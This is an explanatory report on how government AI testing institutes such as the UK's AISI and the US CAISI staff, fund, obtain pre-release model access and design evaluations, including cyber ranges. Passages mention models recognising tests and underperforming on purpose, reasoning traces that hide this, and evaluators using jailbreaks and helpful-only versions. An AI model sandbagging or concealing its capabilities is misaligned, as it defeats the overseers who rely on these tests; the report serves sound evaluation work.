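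Short tours make hiring easier but increase turnover. If people stay two years on average, a team of 30 has to replace about 15 every year. If each newcomer spends six months learning the job and waiting for security clearance, the institute gets only 18 months of full work from them, and it loses know-how whenever one leaves. An institute can cope if it has a permanent core, perhaps a third of the staff, responsible for the test software and the records. These permanent staff are more likely to be good engineers who like public service than famous researchers, and their pay deserves as much attention as the researchers' pay.

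An institute needs a separate plan for security clearance, because long vetting can keep foreign experts out of classified work. New staff can start on public models and unclassified tasks while they wait, since holding off until everyone has clearance would waste months of work from people on short appointments. The institute can also split a test so that only two or three cleared people handle the secret part, such as comparing a model's answer with what the government knows about a real weapon.

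### Changes at the top

CAISI had three leaders between April and August 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, took over and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

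The department gave no reason for Fall's exit, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In August the department named Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as acting director. He was already running the parent institute, so CAISI got only part of his time. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, and other staff had left, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House.

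AISI has also had changes, but fewer. Oliver Ilott was its director in November 2024. Adam Beaumont, previously the top AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in May 2026. Hogarth and Leung had both been there since 2023, so companies and ministers could deal with people they knew while the director changed.

It's hard to say how much the American turnover hurt CAISI. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing carried on as before. While Fall was in charge, the centre also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

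The clearer signs of trouble are in CAISI's results and influence. Transformer compared the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models, and found that they listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI also played only a marginal part in the government's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A director who stayed longer might have pushed harder for CAISI to be involved, but money and politics could explain most of these problems even without the turnover.

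### Conflicts of interest

Critics worry that evaluators who come from AI companies will go easy on their former employers. Some may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. Someone on a two-year tour may hope to return to the company and could hesitate to embarrass a future boss. Even if every evaluator is honest, the public may not believe a favourable finding about a company from someone who used to work there.

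The usual argument for recruiting from AI companies, that the skills are found nowhere else, is weaker now than in 2023, when it was close to true. AISI and CAISI have trained evaluators of their own, and experts in virology and malicious software have always worked outside AI companies too. A new institute could now fill many posts from universities and security agencies, and recruit from AI companies only for the few jobs that need someone who has trained a very large model.

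Rules can deal with financial stakes more easily than with career hopes. Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of about $900 billion. He told the New York Times that, with a mortgage, selling was not a trivial decision. A young researcher whose savings are mostly in company shares might refuse a job that required selling them.

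An institute could let such a person keep the shares but exclude them from testing that company's models. That works in a large team, but in a small one, someone who can't test the models of one of the three or four leading developers may not have enough to do.

The Burns case shows that, without published rules on shares and past employers, a government can also use a candidate's background as a reason to exclude someone it dislikes. Clear rules, applied before the appointment, would protect the public from a compromised evaluator and protect a qualified one from being excluded for political reasons.

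### What it costs

Published budgets for the two institutes seem to disagree, mostly because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology. The $15 million is the better guide to what the centre can spend in 2026, although the appropriation is the more dependable part of it.

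An opinion article in Mint in September 2026 put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and said that the government had given the institute £240 million in 2025. That sum would last a little over three and a half years at that rate, so it looks like a settlement for several years rather than extra yearly income. In May, The Star reported £360 million of government backing, which probably includes funding from before 2025. It cannot include the £120 million that the government announced in October, although that amount and the £240 million also add up to £360 million.

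At the exchange rate The Star used, £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and almost six times its budget with the loan. The gaps reported by ABC News (about eight times) and Transformer (almost six times) are therefore broadly consistent.

The further £120 million was part of the Budget of 28 October 2026. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, linked the money to growing concern about security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury did not say what period the money covers. If AISI spent it evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise from £66 million to about £106 million.

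| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million, or $88 million (September 2026; Mint) | $10 million appropriation (fiscal 2026; Roll Call); about $15 million with the loan (July 2026; Transformer) |
| New money | A further £120 million (October 2026; HM Treasury) | $20 million a year proposed in H.R. 9363 (June 2026; House Science Committee) |
| All staff | About 100 (May 2026; The Star) | Less than a third of AISI's number, so about 30 (July 2026; Transformer) |
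| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers (May 2024; AI Security Institute) | Up to 15 specially paid experts proposed (June 2026; House Science Committee) |
| Leader | Adam Beaumont, interim director (May 2026; The Star) | Arvind Raman, acting director (August 2026; Financial Express) |
| Evaluations completed | 16 models (November 2024; Ilott and Leung) | Include the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (2026; NIST) |

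The number of models an institute has tested is a poor measure of its capacity, because one evaluation might be an afternoon of automated questions and another might take months and include an uplift study with human volunteers.

Salaries account for a small part of AISI's costs. If all 100 employees earned the £145,000 maximum, the pay bill would be £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of the £66 million budget. Senior leaders may earn more, and pensions and taxes add to the total, but most of the budget must still go on other things, such as computing power, outside research and secure systems. A founder who budgets only for salaries will ask for far too little.

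Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money CAISI needs. Obernolte believes it needs closer to $100 million a year, and his draft Great American AI Act included $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He offered an amendment to put $100 million a year into H.R. 9363 but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre required. A House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says the centre could do roughly what it does now with that amount, "maybe a little bit better".

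Computing power is the least predictable cost. An agent that works for hours on a simulated network uses far more than a chatbot answering one question, and a fair test needs many attempts. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the institute pays to use it or negotiates free access. The institute has to find suitable hardware for models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Renting hardware makes sense at first, because needs change quickly and chips lose value, but an institute that handles secret material will eventually need some secure machines of its own.

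A simple way to budget is to run one realistic test, record the cost of its computing time and multiply by the number of models and attempts expected in a year. The institute should then add a generous reserve, because newer agents can work for longer and next year's version of the same test may cost several times as much.

### What to do in-house and what to buy

An institute of 30 or even 100 people needs outside help for some of its work. It may need a laboratory for one study, fifty volunteers for another, or a specialist in industrial control systems for two weeks, and it makes little sense to keep all of these on hand permanently. CAISI, for example, has worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark.

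Outside testers could take over much more of the work. Under the Great American AI Act draft, private auditors would examine the models and the government would supervise the auditors. This could expand capacity faster than government hiring. Gottheimer, who is arguing for his own bill, objects that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, at least for tests that use secret information about weapons, but his objection about capacity is weaker because the government's own centre has only about thirty people.

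The larger risk is that the institute loses the ability to run tests itself. A contractor can report a clear score without disclosing what went wrong during testing. After several years, the institute might employ only contract managers, who can't tell whether a model failed a test or the contractor ran it badly. The institute would also have to accept whatever price the contractor set, since nobody else would know how to run the tests.

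An institute should therefore use its own staff for the parts of testing that require judgement. They need to decide which threats to examine, try to get the best performance from the model, read the records of failed attempts and write the conclusions. They should also build, or at least fully understand, the software that runs the tests, as AISI did with Inspect. Contractors can supply laboratory space, recruit volunteers, write large numbers of draft questions and have human experts attempt the tasks.

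When the institute buys work from a contractor, it can insist on owning the code, questions and full records, and have its own staff repeat part of each test without the contractor's help. If the staff can't do this, the institute has become dependent on the contractor. It should also ask who else the contractor works for. A firm that writes tests for a government while selling services to the companies being tested has a conflict of interest much like that of an evaluator who owns shares in those companies.

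Gifts from AI companies can create dependence too. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such credits may suit a lab that uses AI to detect disease, but a testing body that relied on them would be in a weaker position, because a company unhappy with its findings could let them run out. A testing body would do better to pay for routine model use from its own budget, even when a company offers it free.

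## Getting access to models before release

A testing body can do little with its staff and money unless a developer lets it use a model before release. The terms of access also limit what a test can show. With poor access, an evaluator may miss a dangerous capability that the model has, which is called a false negative.

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in one attempt out of five when its safeguards are off, and the safeguards block nine requests out of ten. If attempts are independent, an evaluator who makes 20 with the safeguards on has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no success. With the safeguards off, that chance falls to about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). The model is equally capable in both cases, and an attacker who later found a way round the safeguards could use its full capability.

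### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators with the least access use the same public interface as every customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that safeguards can hide how capable a model really is, and that caps on requests can leave too few runs for a reliable result. These evaluators also can't start testing until the model is public, when a bad result comes too late to influence the release.

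Some safeguards are separate programs that check each request and answer, blocking the dangerous ones. If the developer switches these filters off, the evaluator can tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer or a filter was blocking its answer. The evaluator should also be able to switch the filters back on to see how much protection they give.

Switching off the filters does not remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. To avoid those, evaluators need a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Without one, they spend much of their time on jailbreaks, and a low score may only mean that they didn't find a good one. But tests on a helpful-only model alone could exaggerate the danger to the public, who will never use it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in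 October 2024, therefore calls for access to both this version and the one the company will release.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. An evaluator might train the model on a few hundred solved virology problems and see whether its score on new ones rises sharply. If it does, the first score understated what a determined user could get from the model. This test matters most when users will be able to fine-tune the model too, as they can with any model they download.

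Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading the full text can help evaluators understand why a model failed a test. The model may have decided to refuse, or recognised the test and held back, and a score alone would count both as a lack of ability. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so evaluators can't treat an innocent-looking record as proof that the model didn't hold back.

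The developer's staff usually know which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model, so AISI wants regular technical discussions with them before and during testing. It also wants the company's internal results for comparison. If the company scores 70 per cent on a similar test and the institute gets 40 per cent, the institute has probably set something up badly. Companies sometimes share much less. OpenAI once told METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's.

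Companies can also give evaluators access to data from inside the model, namely its log-probabilities and activations. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If it would give a dangerous one-word answer 1 per cent of the time, an evaluator who asked 50 times would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing it, while the log-probabilities would show it at once. Activations, the signals passing through the model's network, may help to reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried such methods on models that companies keep private.

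### What evaluators get in practice

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Use before release, with a helpful-only version, the full written reasoning and filters that evaluators can switch off | Basic facts about training and internal tests, and details of the safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
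| AL2 | Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Methods of the internal tests and more detailed settings | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internal workings | Full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

They think the leading companies could clearly reach AL2 today. They assessed current practice from public documents, so private arrangements may be better than they describe.

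The government institutes seem to get substantial access in some areas. NIST said in May 2026 that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown both institutes how some of their safeguards work, including known weaknesses.

Outside evaluators get much less time than the minimum of 20 working days that all three levels assume. In 2025 they had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI was one of two evaluators that had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. A company can't fully make up for this by sharing more documents, because evaluators won't have time to read them. Access to log-probabilities helps a little, because evaluators then need fewer runs to get a precise result.

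Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A skilled outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Deeper access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think existing methods can deal with most of these problems. The model can stay on the company's servers, evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, and one employee can handle all the requests.

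### From promises to agreements

The first arrangements were little more than promises. In 2023 the leading companies told the Biden administration that they would develop AI safely and share details of their models with the new unit in the Commerce Department, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. At the Bletchley summit that November, companies also agreed to work with governments on testing. Such general promises let each company decide which version to share and for how long, but they were enough for AISI to begin pre-deployment testing, which it reported in February 2024.

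The arrangements became more formal in 2024. In April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, as the AI Security Institute announced. In August CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI signed a further research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

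In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and experts from other parts of government can take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because evaluators can't safely enter secret information into a company's ordinary system. But in its announcement, NIST didn't specify a minimum testing window or what would happen if a company withheld a model, so outsiders can't judge how strong the agreements are.

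AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests that rely on voluntary access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the annual report of AISI's parent department.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

A testing body should ask the developer to guarantee that it won't log the test questions. A developer that kept them could, deliberately or by accident, train its next model to refuse those exact questions, making the model look safer than it was. The questions may also reveal which weapons or methods of attack worry the government.

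Such a guarantee is hard to check, and a company has a fair reason to watch what people do with a version that has no safeguards. A reasonable compromise would let the company record who used the model, when and how heavily, but not the content. Technical tools may eventually reduce the need for trust. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

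The company also needs protection from leaks, because an institute may know a model's abilities and release date weeks before the public does, and may be testing a rival's model at the same time. If the institute leaked this information even once, it could lose the trust of every developer.

AISI uses two sets of code names, one for the main AI companies and one for individual pre-deployment tests, so that other people who see a message don't learn which model it concerns. It also divides staff into groups with named members, who see only what their role requires. Specialists regularly try to break into AISI's systems at its request.

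Strict secrecy makes it harder for staff to learn from each other's mistakes, because only a few people might know how a test went. An institute can reduce this problem by writing up the lessons about method without naming the company or the model.

### What fits into two weeks

AISI divides its tests into three tiers, and worrying results in one tier lead to tests in the next. Light tests are automated and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Standard tests need more manual work and take another one to two weeks. Elevated tests take several weeks. The table compares the windows that companies and governments have used or proposed, with elevated tests set at three weeks.

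| Testing window | If each tier takes its shortest time | If each tier takes its longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Light tests | Light tests only half finished |
| 2 weeks | Light and standard tests | Light tests only |
| 20 working days or 30 days (about 4 weeks) | Light and standard tests, and about two weeks of elevated tests | Light and standard tests |
| 90 days (about 13 weeks) | All three tiers, with about eight weeks to spare | All three tiers, with about six weeks to spare |

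A team with two weeks can save some time by overlapping the tiers, because light tests take only a few days. It could connect to the model and check that everything works on the first day, run the light tests on days two to four, and choose the most worrying area on day five. It could then run standard tests in that area on days six to nine and write the report on day ten.

Even this plan leaves no time for elevated tests, which include full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, or for standard tests in the other areas. If a tool breaks on day seven, the team may have to leave out the test that relies on it. The company would also get the report on the last day of the window, too late to fix anything without delaying the release. In an honest report, the team would make clear which areas had only light tests, since AISI itself has low confidence that these show the most a model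 can do.

AISI designs its tests and drafts the structure of its report before it receives the model, so that reviewers can find mistakes without using up days of a short access period.

AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on a proxy model, an earlier version similar to the one the company will release. An institute could then start its slow tests weeks sooner and use the final window to check what had changed. But further training may add capabilities the earlier version lacked, and AISI said that how to define "sufficiently similar" was an open question. A sensible precaution is to run the same light tests on both versions. If the final model does clearly better, the institute shouldn't rely on the earlier results.

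A longer window does not completely solve this problem, because the developer may keep changing the model while evaluators test it. The agreement should therefore require the developer to report any changes and give evaluators time with the final version.

### The dispute over the American window

The time a government gets with a model before release can shrink considerably in negotiation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft of the Trump administration's order on advanced AI gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final order, signed on 2 June 2026, allowed up to 30 days.

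The access period ends when the company plans to share the model with other "trusted partners", so the government may have somewhat longer before the public release. But the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company could offer five and still be within its terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations, which is a much better starting point for evaluators.

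The American scheme is also narrower than CAISI's agreements. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA identifies through a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at biology might not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's power to both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

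### Access that depends on goodwill

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and the British system is voluntary too. One advantage of a voluntary system is that AISI could start testing within months, without waiting for a law. Developers that cooperate willingly may also offer help that is hard to write into law, such as an engineer's advice on why the model keeps failing a task.

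The drawback of voluntary access is that a company can refuse it, delay it or offer a much shorter window. It may do so just when its model is most worrying, or when a competitor is about to release one. TechTarget questions how voluntary the American scheme will be for companies that want government contracts. Such pressure may improve access, but only to those companies' models.

In September 2026, AISI learned that another government can also interfere with its access to models. News reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes a letter in which AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, only organisations in the US could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump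 Policy* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

It is unclear how much access AISI lost, because the reports relied partly on anonymous officials and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spent weeks negotiating to keep the access, which AISI's whole method depends on. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that when asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

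The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September does not make government testers' access to models more secure. Nothing in it legally compels the companies to do anything, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, but an auditor hired by the company does not replace a government's own access to the model.

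### Powers to compel access

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

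These powers are stronger than anything AISI or CAISI has, but they are closer to inspection than to routine testing of every important model before release. The Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it has followed the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly makes up for the lack of routine testing by committing them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. But it does not define "appropriate" precisely, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues developed their three levels.

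British MPs now want legal powers too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned in November that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" and listed the lack of a legal right to access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The government had already proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), an opinion article critical of the plan. Narayan's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, in Infosecurity Magazine, had described the planned changes to the same bill more narrowly, as a way to report and review serious incidents.

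A British law would have limited force against companies based in the US. Its main sanction would be to restrict sales in Britain, which would matter little for a model like Mythos 5.1 that its developer was not offering there. If the US government told a company to withhold a model and the British government ordered the company to hand it over, the company would probably obey the US government. The EU has more leverage because its market is bigger, but its law also applies mainly to models that companies sell or supply in Europe.

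A government should still seek a legal right of access, mainly in case a company selling in its market stops cooperating. The law could set a minimum testing period and require access to a version without safeguards, and leave the details to agreements that are easier to change. The committee would give enforcement to a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This separation should help a company's engineers keep talking openly to the testers, if the law limits what the testers must pass on to the regulator.

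## Designing the first tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed tests that were ready to run, because a company that lends a government its model for two weeks won't wait while the testers write their questions. In 2023 AISI could find few existing tests to copy for the dangers that worried ministers. In October 2024 it published its method for designing tests, which it offered to start a discussion rather than as firm recommendations. The designers begin with a harm, work out how a model could help someone cause it, and only then write a question.

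### From a harm to a task

The first step is risk modelling, which means describing who might cause a particular harm and what they would have to do. AISI says it can't judge risk from test results without this. A model could score 80 per cent in a chemistry exam and still be useless to a poisoner if the exam covered nothing that poisoners find difficult.

In early 2026, AISI published a way to measure how much AI models could help with fraud. Suppose, for example, that an institute worries that chatbots will help inexperienced criminals commit invoice fraud, in which someone poses as a company's supplier and diverts a payment. The criminal has to pick a company, find out who pays its bills, write messages that those people will believe, answer their questions and collect the money through a bank account that the police can't trace. A chatbot could plausibly help with the research and the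 writing, but perhaps not with the bank account. If most would-be fraudsters fail because they can't get such an account, a model that writes perfect messages may not increase fraud much.

Designers then need tests for every step where the model could make a difference. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another. Designers also have to consider different kinds of help, because a novice mainly lacks skill, while an experienced fraudster may want a model that sends a thousand messages in the time it used to take to write one.

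Often nobody can safely or legally test the harmful step itself. The institute can't defraud real companies, so it needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in. It might test whether office workers can pick the model's fake invoices out of a pile of real ones. Workers who know that some invoices are fake will be more suspicious than usual, so this test would probably understate the danger. AISI's designers work with subject experts to gather evidence that each proxy is a fair substitute.

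The test should also match the skill of the person in the risk model. If the concern is what a novice could do, AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. If an engineer wrote a careful prompt for each task, the test would measure how much the model helps someone with an engineer's skill.

### Marking the answers and measuring people

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but AISI learns much more from open questions. A model that picks the right option out of four may only have ruled out three implausible ones. To mark open answers consistently, subject experts write a rubric that lists what a fully or partly correct answer must contain and which alternatives are acceptable.

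A second AI model, the autograder, then applies the rubric to far more answers than the experts could read. AISI compares its scores with those of human experts and revises its instructions until it uses the rubric properly. Suppose that the experts and the autograder mark the same 200 answers and disagree about 20. If the autograder was too generous in ten of those cases and too strict in the other ten, the average score will be about right. If it was too generous in 18 and too strict in two, the rate of agreement will still be 90 per cent, but the institute will overstate what the tested model can do.

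The designers also have people attempt the tasks, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. They have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get, whether they can search the internet and whether to reward good work. A participant paid a flat fee might rush and make the model look better than it is, so AISI considers whether to check that participants are paying attention. For the invoice test, the most useful baseline is probably novices who have a search engine but no chatbot, since they are the people whose abilities the model might change.

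Uplift studies can also help evaluators decide which scores on cheaper, automated tests should cause alarm. If novices begin to succeed at a task when they use a model that scores 60 per cent on them, evaluators can treat 60 per cent as a warning level for later models. They would need to repeat the human study occasionally, since a new model might score the same but be much easier for a novice to use.

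AISI also periodically runs its tests on publicly available models, which gives it scores to compare with a new model's. Trial runs also expose bad tests. If every public model scores 95 per cent, the test is too easy to show an improvement, and if they all score zero, it may be too hard or broken. Evaluators use some tasks to find the prompts and tools that work best, and keep separate tasks for the final score so that they don't tune their prompts to the questions used for scoring.

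### Writing the plan before access begins

Before AISI's staff connect to a new model, they write a test plan and have it approved, a practice scientists call preregistration. The plan covers the risk model, the tasks, the human and model baselines, the scoring and the analysis. It also covers how staff will search for the best prompts, but not the final prompts, which depend on the model.

The plan includes the kind of headline statement that the team expects to make. A team with results in five subject areas and three reasonable ways of scoring them has 15 possible headlines, and at least one will probably look alarming or reassuring by chance. Even honest researchers can be tempted to choose whichever looks most interesting, but they can't if they have already committed to one comparison.

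AISI eventually wants to decide in advance which results would put a model above an agreed danger threshold. Until governments and companies agree on thresholds, an institute can write down which results would lead it to alert a minister. Such a plan shouldn't stop evaluators from reporting unexpected results, as long as they say they weren't looking for them. Some of the most important findings about a new model are likely to be unexpected.

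### What moves a model up a tier

No institute can run every test on every model. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide. It accepts that this could miss other risky systems. It then chooses one of three tiers of testing for each model, light, standard or elevated.

A model moves from light to standard tests if the automated results suggest it is more capable than the previous best model in an area of concern. In the standard tier, staff adjust prompts by hand, develop new attacks on the safeguards and read individual successes and failures. A significant jump in capability, or a worrying result in the standard tier, leads to elevated tests.

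Expert red teamers may take a specific scenario, such as our invoice fraud, and try to get the model's help with each step. Or they may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them get. The second approach is more likely to uncover a route that the risk model left out. However, AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so another expert might get a different result.

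The tiered system depends on its lightest tests, because a model they miss doesn't move on to the later tiers. If light tests catch 90 per cent of the models with a dangerous capability, and standard tests catch 90 per cent of the ones they receive, then 19 of every 100 dangerous models never reach the elevated tier. AISI describes the tiers as a work in progress and says it doesn't yet know how well results in one predict results in the next. An institute could find out by occasionally sending an apparently harmless model to the elevated tier.

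Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss a gradual rise. If five models in a row each score 4 points more than the one before, the total rise is 20 points, yet no single increase may look significant. The triggers should therefore include a fixed score as well as an increase.

### Inspect and the value of shared tools

Most of the work of running a test is the same whatever the subject. Software has to send each task to the model, give it tools if it needs them, hold a conversation over many turns, record everything and mark the result. AISI wrote Inspect to do this. An evaluator who wants to test virology instead of hacking can change the tasks and the rubric and keep the rest.

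AISI released Inspect in 2024 as open-source software, which anyone can use and alter for free. In November that year AISI added dozens of ready-made tests and offered bounties for new ones, and in August 2025 it added a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that by the end of that year governments, companies and academics around the world were using Inspect and some related tools. Agents can produce enormous records of their work, so AISI has also released Scout and Transect, which help evaluators find the important parts. Another tool, optstop, saves computing by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

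A new institute that adopts Inspect can run its first automated test within days, though it will take much longer to learn which tests are worth running. It can also exchange tests with other institutes and compare results without having to check whether differences come from using different testing programs. AISI and CAISI did some of this in their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

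An error in shared software can distort results at every institute that uses it, and developers can train models on any test question that appears online. It therefore makes sense for institutes to share the software and some example tests but keep the most important questions private. The most detailed questions about weapons should stay private anyway for national security.

### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

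AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a good test can become too easy. Many of the early ones were capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles long used to train and rank human hackers. The designer hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the agent has to find it. Marking is automatic because the agent either produces the right text or doesn't. Designers can make the puzzles anything from trivial to very hard.

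AISI first adapted existing public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these matched its risk models poorly. They were too simple and unrealistic, and they rarely included anyone monitoring the system for intruders. AISI then began to build its own cyber ranges, with several operating systems and a more realistic network layout.

It also kept the short tasks, and by spring 2026 it had 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent. The expert tasks still distinguished one generation of models from the next, though the gap between the top two was within the margin of error. The basic tasks no longer distinguished the leading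 models, which had all been solving every one of them since at least February, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI also used short tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete reliably, which AISI defined as 80 per cent of the time. It measured a task's length by how long a human expert would need. The longest task in this set would take 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. By May 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). Without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) explains.

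The ranges were meant to be much harder, because an attacker has to link many steps and recover from mistakes. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. NIST estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to move from one part to another until it controls the whole network.

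In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the same model's development) finished in 6 of 10. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Even allowing for the wide margin of error with ten attempts, AISI concluded that a new version of an existing model can change the institute's estimates as much as a new release can. An institute that tests only the first version might miss the change.

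Both ranges were easier than a real attack in that the simulated companies had no security staff watching for intruders, so a noisy attack worked as well as a quiet one. The designers had also planted the weaknesses that made up the route, so every model was looking for a route that AISI knew existed.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI built the hardest, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and deliberately left out any planned route to the goal.

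Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives many details from AISI's technical report. The fictional company had separate networks for its offices, its system managers and its researchers. Its defences included encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines. The agent began on an attacker's computer, again without passwords. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover a secret that would give it control of the research network.

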